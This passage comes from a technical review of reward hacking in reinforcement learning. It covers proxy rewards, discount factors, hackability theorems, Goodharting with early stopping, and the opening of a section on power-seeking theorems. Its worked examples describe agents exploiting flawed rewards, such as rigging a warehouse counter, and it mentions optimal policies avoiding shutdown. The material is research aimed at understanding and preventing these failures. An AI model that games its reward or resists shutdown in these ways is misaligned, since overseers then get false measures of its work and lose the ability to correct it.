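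Now suppose β is only 0.02. The instrumental state has a relative value about 979 higher than the common state, because an agent there has already got through the long wait and is one step from the goal. If we set the proxy to 0 in the common state, it is 18.6 in the instrumental state and about 1,000 at the goal. Staying in the instrumental state then earns 18.6 proxy reward per step, while repeatedly travelling to the goal earns an average of about 10 per step, so the proxy-optimal agent stops one step short of the goal and stays there forever.

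Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, if M is large enough and p is small enough. The theorem is consistent with the uniform bound because a slight conflation can be a large error. In this example, the proxy is wrong by 19.6 in the instrumental state, twice the best policy's reward per step.

The discount factor appears only in the definition of V*, as a limit in which γ approaches 1. The theorem itself concerns average reward, so it gives no threshold horizon. If we discount the proxy rewards in the numerical example, stopping short of the goal becomes optimal once γ reaches about 0.991, an effective horizon of roughly 113 steps. Agents with shorter horizons move on to the goal, where the reward of 1,000 is only a step away.

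A standard way of learning rewards can conflate reward with value. Suppose people compare short clips of behaviour and consider where each clip is likely to lead, while the learning algorithm assumes that they count only the rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip is a single transition and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In their example with p = 0.01, using V* as the reward makes stopping short optimal once M is slightly above 1. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

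Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in a state with high value but low reward. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going to get the key. But the theorem covers only the three-state example, and they say their definition is probably too restrictive for real learned rewards.

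### A wrong discount factor as a reward error

It is safer to reward an agent for increases in value than for being in a valuable state. This is the idea behind potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Designers choose a number φ(s), the potential, for each state and add the following term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

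Over an endless run, the discounted terms cancel in pairs and leave −φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No policy can change the starting state, so shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and an agent can't gain from it by walking in circles.

The cancellation works only if the agent optimises with the discount factor that the designers used in the shaping term. If it uses γ′ instead, the term splits into two parts:

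γφ(s′) − φ(s) = [γ′φ(s′) − φ(s)] − (γ′−γ)φ(s′)

The bracketed term doesn't change which policies are optimal at discount γ′, but the remainder is an error in the reward. With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99, the remainder is a penalty of 0.9 on every step that ends in a state with potential φ = 10.

Suppose the warehouse agent starts at a packing bench with potential 10, where it packs one parcel per step. It could move to a back room with potential 0, where it would pack one parcel every five steps. At γ′ = 0.99, the true return is 100 at the bench and 20 in the back room. The remainder cuts the reward at the bench to 0.1 per step, for a return of 10, so the agent moves to the back room. The designers lose 80 of the 100 even though they counted every parcel correctly. That is a loss of 0.8 per step, within the 0.9 that the uniform bound allows after the reward is shifted by a constant.

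A potential of 10 is a natural choice for the bench because it is the value of honest work at γ = 0.9. When the reward is steady and the potential is chosen this way, the remainder cancels a fraction (γ′−γ)/(1−γ) of the reward. This fraction equals 1 − H/H′, where H and H′ are the effective horizons for γ and γ′. Doubling the horizon therefore cancels half the reward, whether γ goes from 0.9 to 0.95 or from 0.99 to 0.995, so even a small change in γ can be a large error when γ is near 1.

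If γ′ is lower than γ, the remainder changes sign and becomes a bonus for being in states with high potential. When φ is a value function, this bonus adds value to the reward, much as in the conflation that Marklund and colleagues study. Designers who shorten the horizon of an agent with a shaped reward therefore also need to rebuild the shaping term.

### Inferring a reward under the wrong discount

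The same remainder causes trouble when designers infer a reward from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an agent's policy. It must assume a model of the agent's behaviour, for example that the agent acts optimally, or that it is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it takes better actions with higher probability. These models include a discount factor.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the standard models of behaviour aren't robust to a wrong discount factor. If shaping a reward doesn't change the behaviour a model predicts, then inference with the wrong γ can't guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies. This holds in every environment where actions affect the next state in at least one state. The observed behaviour fits the true reward and every shaped version of it equally well. These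 rewards all rank policies identically at the agent's own γ, but at any other γ the shaping no longer cancels out, so the rankings differ. Skalse and Abate found the result surprising, since researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely find out which value a person used. One exception is a reward that is nonzero for only a single transition, because γ then doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

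The 2022 theorem requires exactly the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly equal discount factors would give similar results, but their later work contradicts this. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring shaping, overall scale and other differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. Using this kind of distance, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a small error in γ does not guarantee a small error in the learned reward.

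The shaping remainder, (γ′−γ)φ, shows how this can happen, because the observed behaviour does not limit the size of φ. If the discount factors differ by 0.0001 and the potential is 10,000, the reward shifts by 1 per step. This is a worst case, and an algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards might never select one with such a large potential. According to the 2022 paper, restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples.

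There may be no correct γ for human behaviour. Many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+kt) for some constant k. With k = 1, delaying a reward by one step multiplies its weight by 0.5 if the reward was immediate, by 0.9 if it was 8 steps away, and by 0.99 if it was 98 steps away.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gym membership to show how non-exponential discounting can reverse a person's plans. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later gives 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go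 home. Only exponential discounting, with weights γᵗ, rules out such reversals. An observer who sees someone pay for a membership and never use it could wrongly conclude that they enjoy owning one. Knowing how the person discounts would not solve the problem, because Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observations of an agent with non-exponential discounting are generally not enough to identify the correct optimal policy.

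## Does any horizon make a flawed reward safe to optimise?

Regret measures the damage at the end of optimisation. Training can stop at any of the many policies it passes through, so designers might want the stronger guarantee that no change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Almost no imperfect reward provides this guarantee, and shortening the horizon hardly helps, but the horizon does affect how much true reward such a change can lose.

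### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, comes out in opposite order under them:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise the rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count as disagreement, so two rewards can be unhackable even if one ranks two policies equally and the other doesn't. The definition depends on the set of policies and on the environment, which includes γ.

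Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. The two rewards may be equivalent, meaning that they rank every policy in the set identically. Or one may be trivial, meaning that it gives every policy in the set the same return, so it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the other reward. A trivial proxy is useless, since every policy is optimal for it.

Designers might hope for something in between, a proxy that leaves out details of the true reward without contradicting it. One such proxy is a simplification, which turns at least one of the true reward's strict rankings into a tie, reverses none, and keeps all existing ties.

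Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much.

If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts each as 1, the proxy is a simplification, because any two rooms together are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the true and proxy rewards become a hackable pair. The proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, but they are worth only 2.5.

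The unhackable cases require the robot to choose deterministically whether to clean each room. If it can randomise, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5, and nothing else, earns an expected 0.5 under both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and halves the true return. A shorter horizon couldn't prevent this, because the robot makes a single decision and has no future rewards to discount.

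### Why different rewards must disagree

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers any set of stationary policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The set of all stochastic stationary policies meets this condition, so a non-trivial proxy is hackable on it unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

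The proof relies on return being linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward picks out a single direction in the solid of achievable visit counts in which return rises fastest. Start from a policy that takes every action with some positive probability in every state. Its visit counts determine its action probabilities:

π(a | s) = η(s, a) / Σₐ′ η(s, a′)

Any small change to the visit counts that respects the flow constraints therefore corresponds to a nearby policy. Let u and v be arrows of length 1 that point, within the solid, in the directions in which J₁ and J₂ rise fastest, and let θ be the angle between them. Now move a short distance in the direction u − v. The two returns change in proportion to

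u · (u − v) = 1 − cos θ and v · (u − v) = −(1 − cos θ)

If θ is nonzero, J₁ rises and J₂ falls, so the pair is hackable. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically by linearity.

Joar Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* (2025), gives a simpler argument for agents that can remember the past. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best for both and another is worst for both. An agent with memory can toss a weighted coin once, at the start, to decide which of the two to follow. As the probability of choosing the best policy goes from 0 to 1, the return of this mixed policy rises linearly from minimum to maximum under both rewards. Any other policy has the same return as the mixed policy at some probability α under the first reward and some β under the second. If α and β differed, mixing with a probability halfway between them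 would give a higher return than that other policy under one reward and a lower return under the other, which unhackability rules out. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the rewards are equivalent.

This argument works unchanged at any discount factor above 0. The theorem for stationary policies doesn't weaken as γ falls either. The solid's shape depends on γ, but its interior has the same number of dimensions at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, and the proof relies only on that.

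### What happens at γ = 0

At γ = 0 the formula for recovering action probabilities can fail, because it divides by the visits to a state and only starting states have any. If a run can start in every state, the proof goes through unchanged. Otherwise it needs a small repair. The return is now

J(π) = Σₛ d₀(s) Σₐ π(a | s) R(s, a)

This is linear in the action probabilities at the starting states, so the same short move shows that the theorem still holds. But equivalence becomes much easier to achieve, because errors outside the starting states make no difference. Two rewards are equivalent if, in the starting states, one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a number that depends only on the state.

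Every run in the warehouse starts with an untouched counter, and the two rewards agree on every action available at that point. They are therefore equivalent at γ = 0, and the flawed reward is formally safe. This isn't very reassuring, because the definition applies the same γ to both rewards, so the true return also ignores everything after the first step. If some runs started with a rigged counter and the agent could choose between packing a parcel and letting the counter run, the pair would be hackable even at γ = 0.

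### The size of the hack in the warehouse

To see what happens above γ = 0, we can use the warehouse without the bait and add an idle action that gives 0 under both rewards. The exploit takes ten steps to set up and then raises the counter by 2 per step. Honest work has a normalised return of 1 under both rewards, while the exploit has a normalised return of x = 2γ¹⁰ under the proxy and 0 under the true reward.

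Suppose the agent must commit to one of these three policies. Idling and the exploit earn the same true reward, so the proxy can reverse only the ranking of honest work and the exploit. It does so when x exceeds 1, which happens when γ is above the same threshold of 0.933. At the threshold, the two rewards still count as unhackable under the definition, even though the exploit ties for the best proxy return and earns no true reward.

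The result also depends on the agent having to finish rigging once it starts. If it could stop after nine steps and pack parcels from then on, it would earn γ⁹ under both rewards. For γ above 0.5, the exploit has a higher proxy return than that, so the pair would be hackable.

A stochastic policy can divide its normalised visits between the three activities in any proportions. If honest work gets a share w and the exploit a share q, the true return is w and the proxy return is w + xq. An agent that works slightly less than a fraction x of the time and idles for the rest has true and proxy returns just under x. If it switches entirely to the exploit, its proxy return rises to x and its true return falls to 0.

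A change that raises the proxy return can reduce w by at most the smaller of x and 1. For the proxy return to rise, the fall in w must be smaller than x times the increase in q, and q can't increase by more than 1, so w must fall by less than x. When x is above 1, an agent can go straight from full honest work to the exploit and lose all of w.

| γ | Effective horizon | Exploit's proxy return, x | Largest true loss per step | Hackable among the three deterministic policies? |
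|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | no |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.056 | 0.056 | no |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.21 | no |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | no |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.20 | 1 | yes |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.81 | 1 | yes |

Among stochastic policies, a reward hack exists at every discount factor above 0, but at γ = 0.5 it reduces the true return by at most 0.2% of the return from doing the task as intended.

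These small losses depend on the designers discounting as steeply as the agent. Suppose the agent uses γ = 0.5 and the designers judge it at γ = 0.99. A policy that idles 2% of the time has a normalised return of 0.98 for both. A policy that works, but starts rigging with probability 1% at each step, has a proxy return of 0.9802 at γ = 0.5 and a true return of about 0.50 at γ = 0.99. Switching to it raises the proxy return very slightly and lowers the designers' return by 0.48 per step. The rigged counter contributes almost nothing here, since the agent would prefer the second policy even with a correct reward. It hardly values the work it will stop doing about a hundred steps from now.

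### Do near-optimal policies escape?

Skalse and colleagues proved that their theorem still applies if only policies close to optimal for the proxy are counted, to leave out behaviour unlikely in a competent agent, such as idling for 30% of the time. However small the permitted shortfall from the best proxy return, the remaining policies still contain an open set. The theorem also applies to nearly deterministic policies, such as those of an agent that occasionally explores. Skalse's summary adds policies close to a given base policy. Penalties for straying from a reference policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues studied, can therefore limit the loss but can't make the rewards unhackable.

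The size of the loss again depends on γ. If we allow only policies whose normalised proxy return is within 0.01 of the best, a change that improves proxy return in the warehouse can reduce true return by at most 0.01 · x/(1−x), provided x is no more than 0.99. That limit is 0.00002 at γ = 0.5, 0.023 at γ = 0.9 and 0.30 at γ = 0.93. At γ = 0.93, just below the threshold, the exploit earns nearly as much proxy return as honest work, so an agent that idles 1% of the time can lose nearly a third of its true return while improving its proxy return.

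### Finite sets of policies

Restricting the agent to finitely many policies does allow unhackable proxies. A second theorem by Skalse and colleagues states that, for any reward and any finite set of policies, some non-trivial reward is unhackable with respect to the first and not equivalent to it. In the proof, the reward table changes gradually from R₁ to −R₁, so all rankings have reversed by the end. Because returns change continuously, the first strict ranking to change must become a tie before it can reverse. At that moment, the reward table ties at least two policies that R₁ ranks strictly, but it doesn't reverse any of R₁'s rankings.

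*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this theorem, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, there is only one comparison, so the first tie makes the whole reward trivial. The warehouse meets the condition because the visit counts for honest work, idling and the exploit form a triangle.

The finite-set theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but the designers' own proxy may not be one. Skalse's summary describes the result as "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", because the new reward can be a tiny perturbation of the original that is almost the same on the given policies. Building such a proxy could require knowing the true reward almost completely. Below γ = 0.933, the warehouse example gives a more natural pair of rewards that is unhackable on its three deterministic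 policies, but an agent that sometimes idles or explores at random follows a policy outside that set.

### Allowing small disagreements

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because it is symmetric. Some policies have a low proxy return and a very high true return, but an agent is unlikely to come across them. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is not going to solve climate change along the way. A reversal involving such a policy makes a pair hackable but poses little danger. They also stress that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur.

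Elsewhere in the same paper, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim about hackability better than the claim about safety. At γ = 0.5 the warehouse proxy is hackable, yet increasing its return can lower the true reward by at most 0.002 per step if the designers share the agent's discount factor.

One remedy they suggest is to count a reversal only if it costs more than some tolerance τ of true return. With this change, a short enough horizon makes the warehouse proxy safe, because the largest loss, 2γᵏ, falls below any positive tolerance as γ decreases. For τ = 0.01 per step, γ must be at most 0.589 (an effective horizon of about 2.4 steps) when the set-up takes ten steps, and at most 0.948 (about 19 steps) when it takes a hundred. To choose such a horizon, the designers would need to know how quickly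 an agent could set up an exploit and how much proxy reward the exploit would then bring.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a general safe horizon for a related problem, in which the reward is correct but the agent plans with an inaccurate model of the environment. Its authors call two models τ-exploitable if some pair of policies comes out in opposite order by more than τ under each model, measured in ordinary discounted return. Let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, in total variation distance, meaning the most by which the probability of any set of next states can be wrong. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal is possible if the effective horizon is at most

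H = ½ · [1 + τ + √((1−τ)² + 4τ/δ)]

For τ = 1 this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% allows 101. The bound is tight, so any longer horizon is unsafe for some model with the same error.

The same reasoning gives a safe horizon for reward errors of at most ε, which change any policy's return by at most ε/(1−γ). If the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by more than τ, then the changes in the two policies' returns must add up to more than 2τ. This is impossible if the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most τ/ε. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore extends the safe horizon a hundredfold for rewards, but only about tenfold for models, where errors compound because a wrong transition also affects where the agent goes next.

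At γ = 0, return doesn't depend on transitions, so an inaccurate transition model does no harm, but an error in the immediate reward still can. In the warehouse, ε is 2, so the general reward bound guarantees nothing at τ = 1. The longer safe horizons above depend on knowing that the error comes at the end of a long set-up.

### Checking only two policies

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the policies an agent can adopt or the amount of optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) applies the definition to a set of two policies. The method first trains an agent on a hand-written reward. People then compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and the method learns a correction to the reward from their preferences. It repeats these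 steps with the corrected reward.

They prove that if the optimal policy for the corrected reward stops changing from one round to the next, it earns at least as much true return as the reference policy. The corrected reward also ranks that policy at least as high as the reference policy, because the policy is optimal for that reward. The corrected and true rewards are therefore unhackable relative to those two policies. The proof assumes noiseless preferences over every pair of trajectories from the two policies, and a corrected reward that fits all those preferences. It also assumes that people judge a trajectory by how far its decisions fall short of optimal, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe as a strong assumption in their experiments.

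The guarantee holds at any horizon, but it covers only a single comparison. If the warehouse had a second exploit that neither policy used, the corrected reward could still overvalue it. In experiments with simulated preferences, training for longer on the corrected reward gave the same or better true returns in traffic and pandemic simulations, but eventually made them worse in a simulation of insulin treatment. The insulin task had the longest episodes, at 5,760 steps against 300 and 192, but the experiments didn't vary episode length within a task, so they can't show whether the horizon was responsible.

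## Do far-sighted agents lose more when a proxy is over-optimised?

Training on a flawed reward often improves the true return for a while before making it worse. This is called Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically, derive a rule for when to stop training, and test whether the discount factor affects how far the true return falls. In their random environments, far-sighted agents lose only very slightly more. In the warehouse, the discount factor determines whether the true return falls at all.

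### Why the true return rises before it falls

The explanation is based on how a policy's visit counts move during training through the geometric solid formed by all achievable visit counts. Karwowski and colleagues model training as steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, and they expect most training algorithms to follow a roughly similar path.

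If training starts from a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, the policy's visit counts start inside the solid, and steepest ascent moves them straight along the proxy's direction. Let θ be the angle between this direction and the true reward's direction. The true return changes in proportion to cos θ per unit of distance, so it rises if θ is less than 90°.

Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, for example because the probability of some action has dropped to zero. It then turns and follows the face in a direction that still raises the proxy return but may lower the true return. In two dimensions, the true return can fall only if θ is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to the face. The path turns again at each new face, and the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. The path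 therefore gets closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, and the true return becomes more likely to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues call θ the projected angle. They calculate it by projecting each reward table onto the space that the solid occupies, which removes everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, and measuring the angle between the results. The projection removes the shaping terms γφ(s′) − φ(s), so it depends on γ, as does the shape of the solid. The projected angle between the same two reward tables can therefore be small at one discount factor and large at another.

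The normalised drop height measures how far the true return falls, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. It is the highest true return reached as optimisation increases, minus the true return at full optimisation. A drop height of 0.2 means the agent ends up 20% of the full range below its peak.

The true return can fall even without delayed rewards. Suppose an agent chooses once between honest work, idling and an exploit, with proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 1.1 and true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. It starts by picking each option with probability one third. Steepest ascent on the proxy eliminates idling first, which raises the true return from 0.33 to 0.48. It then shifts the agent from honest work to the exploit, and the true return falls to 0.

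### How γ changes the path in the warehouse

In the warehouse with a ten-step set-up and an idle action, the solid is the triangle between honest work, idling and the exploit. Suppose training starts from a policy that divides its normalised visits equally between the three, for a true return of 0.33 per step. Steepest ascent then gives:

| γ | Angle θ | True return at the first boundary | True return at full optimisation | Drop height |
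|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3° | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 60° | 0.51 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 84° | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 89.8° | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

At γ = 0.7, the exploit pays off too late to matter much, so the two rewards point in almost the same direction. At both 0.9 and 0.95, the path reaches the edge between honest work and the exploit, then turns towards honest work at 0.9 and towards the exploit at 0.95. The direction changes at 0.933, where the exploit becomes optimal for the proxy.

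The drop height jumps from 0 to about 0.40 at this threshold, then shrinks as γ rises because the true return climbs less before it starts to fall. Regret stays at 1 per step. Drop height compares the final policy with the best policy reached during training, and that best policy may be much worse than honest work.

The drop height also depends on where training starts. If the agent initially chooses between packing, idling and rigging with equal probability at each step, the drop is only 0.05 at γ = 0.95 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Such an agent soon starts rigging by chance, so it has little true return to lose.

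### When to stop training

Suppose the designers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, but not which reward in that range it is. Theorem 1 tells them when moving from policy A to policy B could do harm. Some reward within θ of the proxy ranks A above B exactly when

[J_R̃(B) − J_R̃(A)] / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖MR̃‖

‖·‖ is Euclidean length and MR̃ is the projected proxy. The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance, which equals cos φ · ‖MR̃‖, where φ is the angle between the move and the proxy's direction. The least favourable true reward is tilted a further θ away from the move, so its return falls when φ + θ exceeds 90°, that is, when cos φ < sin θ.

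Corollary 1 turns this into a stopping rule for any training path on which the gain per unit of distance keeps falling. Training stops at the first policy whose next step would satisfy the inequality. Up to that point, no step lowers the true return, whichever reward within θ is the true one. This policy also has the best worst-case true return of any on the path, if we compare rewards of equal magnitude. The corollary states the inequality correctly, but the paper's pseudocode appears to reverse it, since an agent that followed the pseudocode literally would usually stop before its first step.

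The guarantee depends on the designers' value for θ. If it is too low, Goodharting can in the worst case be as bad as without the rule. If it is too high, training stops earlier than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, or from occasional expensive evaluations of the true reward. An estimate made at one discount factor may be badly wrong at another, because the angle in the warehouse rises from 3° at γ = 0.7 to 84° at γ = 0.95.

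Even with the right θ, the rule can stop training that would have raised the true return. In the warehouse, it stops at the boundary at both γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.95, this keeps the true return at 0.37 instead of letting it fall to 0. At γ = 0.9, it leaves the true return at 0.51, although further training would have raised it to 1. The rule has to stop there because further training would have lowered the return under some other reward 60° from the proxy.

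In the paper's experiments, early stopping prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The average loss was lowest in randomly generated MDPs and highest in a grid where the agent could slip off a cliff. In the random MDPs the median loss was only about 0.1%, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the loss.

Designers could also improve the proxy whenever training reaches the stopping point, then resume training. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this leads to the optimal policy for the true reward if designers can keep obtaining better proxies whose error bounds shrink to zero. Another of their methods searches all policies for the one with the best worst-case return over rewards within the angle θ of the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach,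 training policies against a set of plausible proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

### A regret bound that grows with the horizon

Karwowski and colleagues also bound the regret of a policy reached by steepest ascent. For rewards of length 1,

regret ≤ diameter of the solid − (distance from the starting policy) · cos θ

The diameter is the greatest distance between the visit counts of any two policies. It is at most 2/(1−γ), which the paper calls a crude bound. This bound is 2 per step at every discount factor, so the formula doesn't predict that far-sighted agents lose more per step.

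The bound can also fail once the path has turned, because its proof uses a true gain of cos θ per unit of distance, which is correct only up to the first boundary. In the example with a single choice, if training starts from a policy that almost always works honestly and ends at the exploit, the agent loses a true return of 1, but the formula gives a maximum loss of only 0.81 with the exact diameter, √2.

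### What the experiments found

To see how common Goodharting is, Karwowski and colleagues generated grids, trees and random MDPs, with discount factors of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. For each environment they drew a true reward and another reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to get ten proxies.

The experiments varied the optimisation pressure in two ways. One adds a bonus for random behaviour to the proxy and gradually reduces that bonus. The other makes the agent Boltzmann-rational and gradually increases its preference for better actions. Of the 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a drop in true return. This figure combines all four discount factors, and the paper says the dataset was too sparse and varied too many parameters at once to isolate the effect of any one.

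A separate experiment varied only γ, drawing it uniformly between 0 and 1. It used random MDPs with 8 to 64 states, 2 to 16 actions and 1 to 4 terminal states, where a run ends. The fitted line was:

drop height = 0.00326 + 0.00696γ

Myopic agents lose less on average, but γ explains almost none of the variation between cases. The fitted drop rises from about 0.3% of the return range at γ = 0 to 1% as γ approaches 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.00504 to 0.00888 for the slope. The correlation between γ and drop height was 0.071, so γ explained about 0.5% of the variance (0.005, rounded to 0.01 in the paper). The angle between the proxy and the true reward had a correlation of 0.29 with drop height and explained about 8% of the variance.

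The paper gives a sample size of 1,000 for this experiment, which doesn't fit its other statistics. With 1,000 points, a correlation of 0.071 would have a p-value of about 0.02, but the paper reports one of about 10⁻¹². A p-value that small requires nearly 10,000 points, which would fit 1,000 environments with ten proxies each. Ten proxies from the same environment share its transitions and discount factor, so they aren't independent, and the published confidence interval is probably too narrow. In the extreme case where all ten behaved identically, the slope would still be positive but much less certain, with an interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.013.

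The experiment also included few long horizons. When γ is uniform between 0 and 1, half of the agents have an effective horizon below two steps, a tenth have one above ten steps and only a hundredth have one above a hundred. The fitted line is also straight in γ, so it predicts the same increase of 0.0006 whether γ rises from 0.10 to 0.19 or from 0.90 to 0.99. The first change lengthens the effective horizon from 1.1 to 1.2 steps, and the second lengthens it from 10 to 100. These results are therefore weak evidence about agents that plan over hundreds of steps.

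### Why the effect may be so small

Karwowski and colleagues don't explain the size of the effect. A plausible but untested explanation is that their random environments contain few exploits that take many steps to set up.

Each action in a random MDP can lead to almost any state. With 36 states and nine actions, even the best action for reaching a particular next state gets there only about 8% of the time. An agent therefore can't reliably carry out a specific sequence of ten steps, unlike the agent that rigs the warehouse counter. Its current state and action also have little influence on where it will be more than a few steps later, so once the effective horizon is longer than that, raising γ further changes little.

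Terminal states also limit the horizon. If two or three of the 36 states are terminal and the agent moves at random, a run lasts about 14 steps on average, so an agent with γ = 0.99 has little more future to consider than one with γ = 0.95.

In the warehouse, by contrast, every rigging step succeeds and the rigged counter runs forever. Averaging over many such warehouses with different set-up times would probably show a stronger relationship between γ and regret. The relationship between γ and drop height is harder to predict, because drop height can shrink as γ rises above the threshold. A good test would vary γ in environments where multi-step set-ups reliably succeed, and report both regret and drop height.

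Task length seems to matter more in at least one realistic setting. *SpecBench* (2026) found that among coding agents, the 90th percentile of its measure of reward hacking rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. But program size is not a discount factor, and larger programs also give agents more places to cheat.

### Goodhart theorems since 2024

Later theorems describe other conditions under which optimising a proxy backfires. However, neither Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound nor the safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for how the fall in true return depends on γ.

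Other papers study how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers a goal and a measure that differs from it by a random error. Goodhart's law is very weak if the error is normally distributed, but strong if extreme errors are common enough, following a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. In the strong case, among the options with the highest measured scores, a higher score goes with a worse result on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) distinguishes different strengths of the effect without assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

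These conditions concern the distribution of errors, which the horizon can change. A longer horizon reduces the effect of independent errors because they partly cancel. If the proxy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 at every step, the error in the normalised return has a standard deviation of 0.23 at γ = 0.9 and 0.07 at γ = 0.99. But an error that persists once the agent has set it up doesn't cancel. The warehouse exploit's normalised proxy return exceeds its true return by 0.70 at γ = 0.9 and by 1.81 at γ = 0.99. So whether far-sighted agents lose more may depend largely on whether errors in the reward persist.

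Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study what happens as an agent becomes more capable when rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, moderately capable agents produce valuable outcomes, and sufficiently capable agents cause catastrophes. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold, which can be no higher than the value of the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward.

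They illustrate this with a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. An agent that acts at random would struggle to get a code change accepted, so it could do little damage. A highly capable agent could find extreme ways to score well on a flawed measure of the grid's performance. To make such an agent safe, its designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

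This model has no discount factor. An outcome can be an agent's entire sequence of observations, so a longer horizon would mean more possible outcomes. With two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 sequences of ten steps and more than a million of twenty. But this doesn't necessarily make the designers' task harder. If the designers cared only about the final observation, they could specify what they wanted just as briefly for twenty steps as for ten.

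## Do optimal policies seek power more as the discount factor approaches one?

The results so far compare one proxy with one true reward. Power-seeking theorems instead describe what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions. For example, if avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions, it may well be optimal for a flawed one too, whatever the flaw.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of this tendency. Some of their theorems hold at every discount factor but require an exact symmetry that few environments have. Others apply to many more environments but cover only average reward, which they treat as the case γ = 1. Simple examples with γ below 1 show that a longer horizon often raises the share of rewards that favour keeping options open, but the amount of power at stake can rise, stay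 the same or shrink to zero.

All these theorems assume optimal policies in finite MDPs. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the approach to other ways of making decisions. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges.

### Options as visit counts

Turner and colleagues start from an MDP without a reward and treat γ as a variable. They describe each deterministic policy by its occupancy measure from a given state, summing out the actions because rewards here depend only on the state, and call the result a visit distribution. The set of visit distributions available from a state describes every way an agent there can affect its return.

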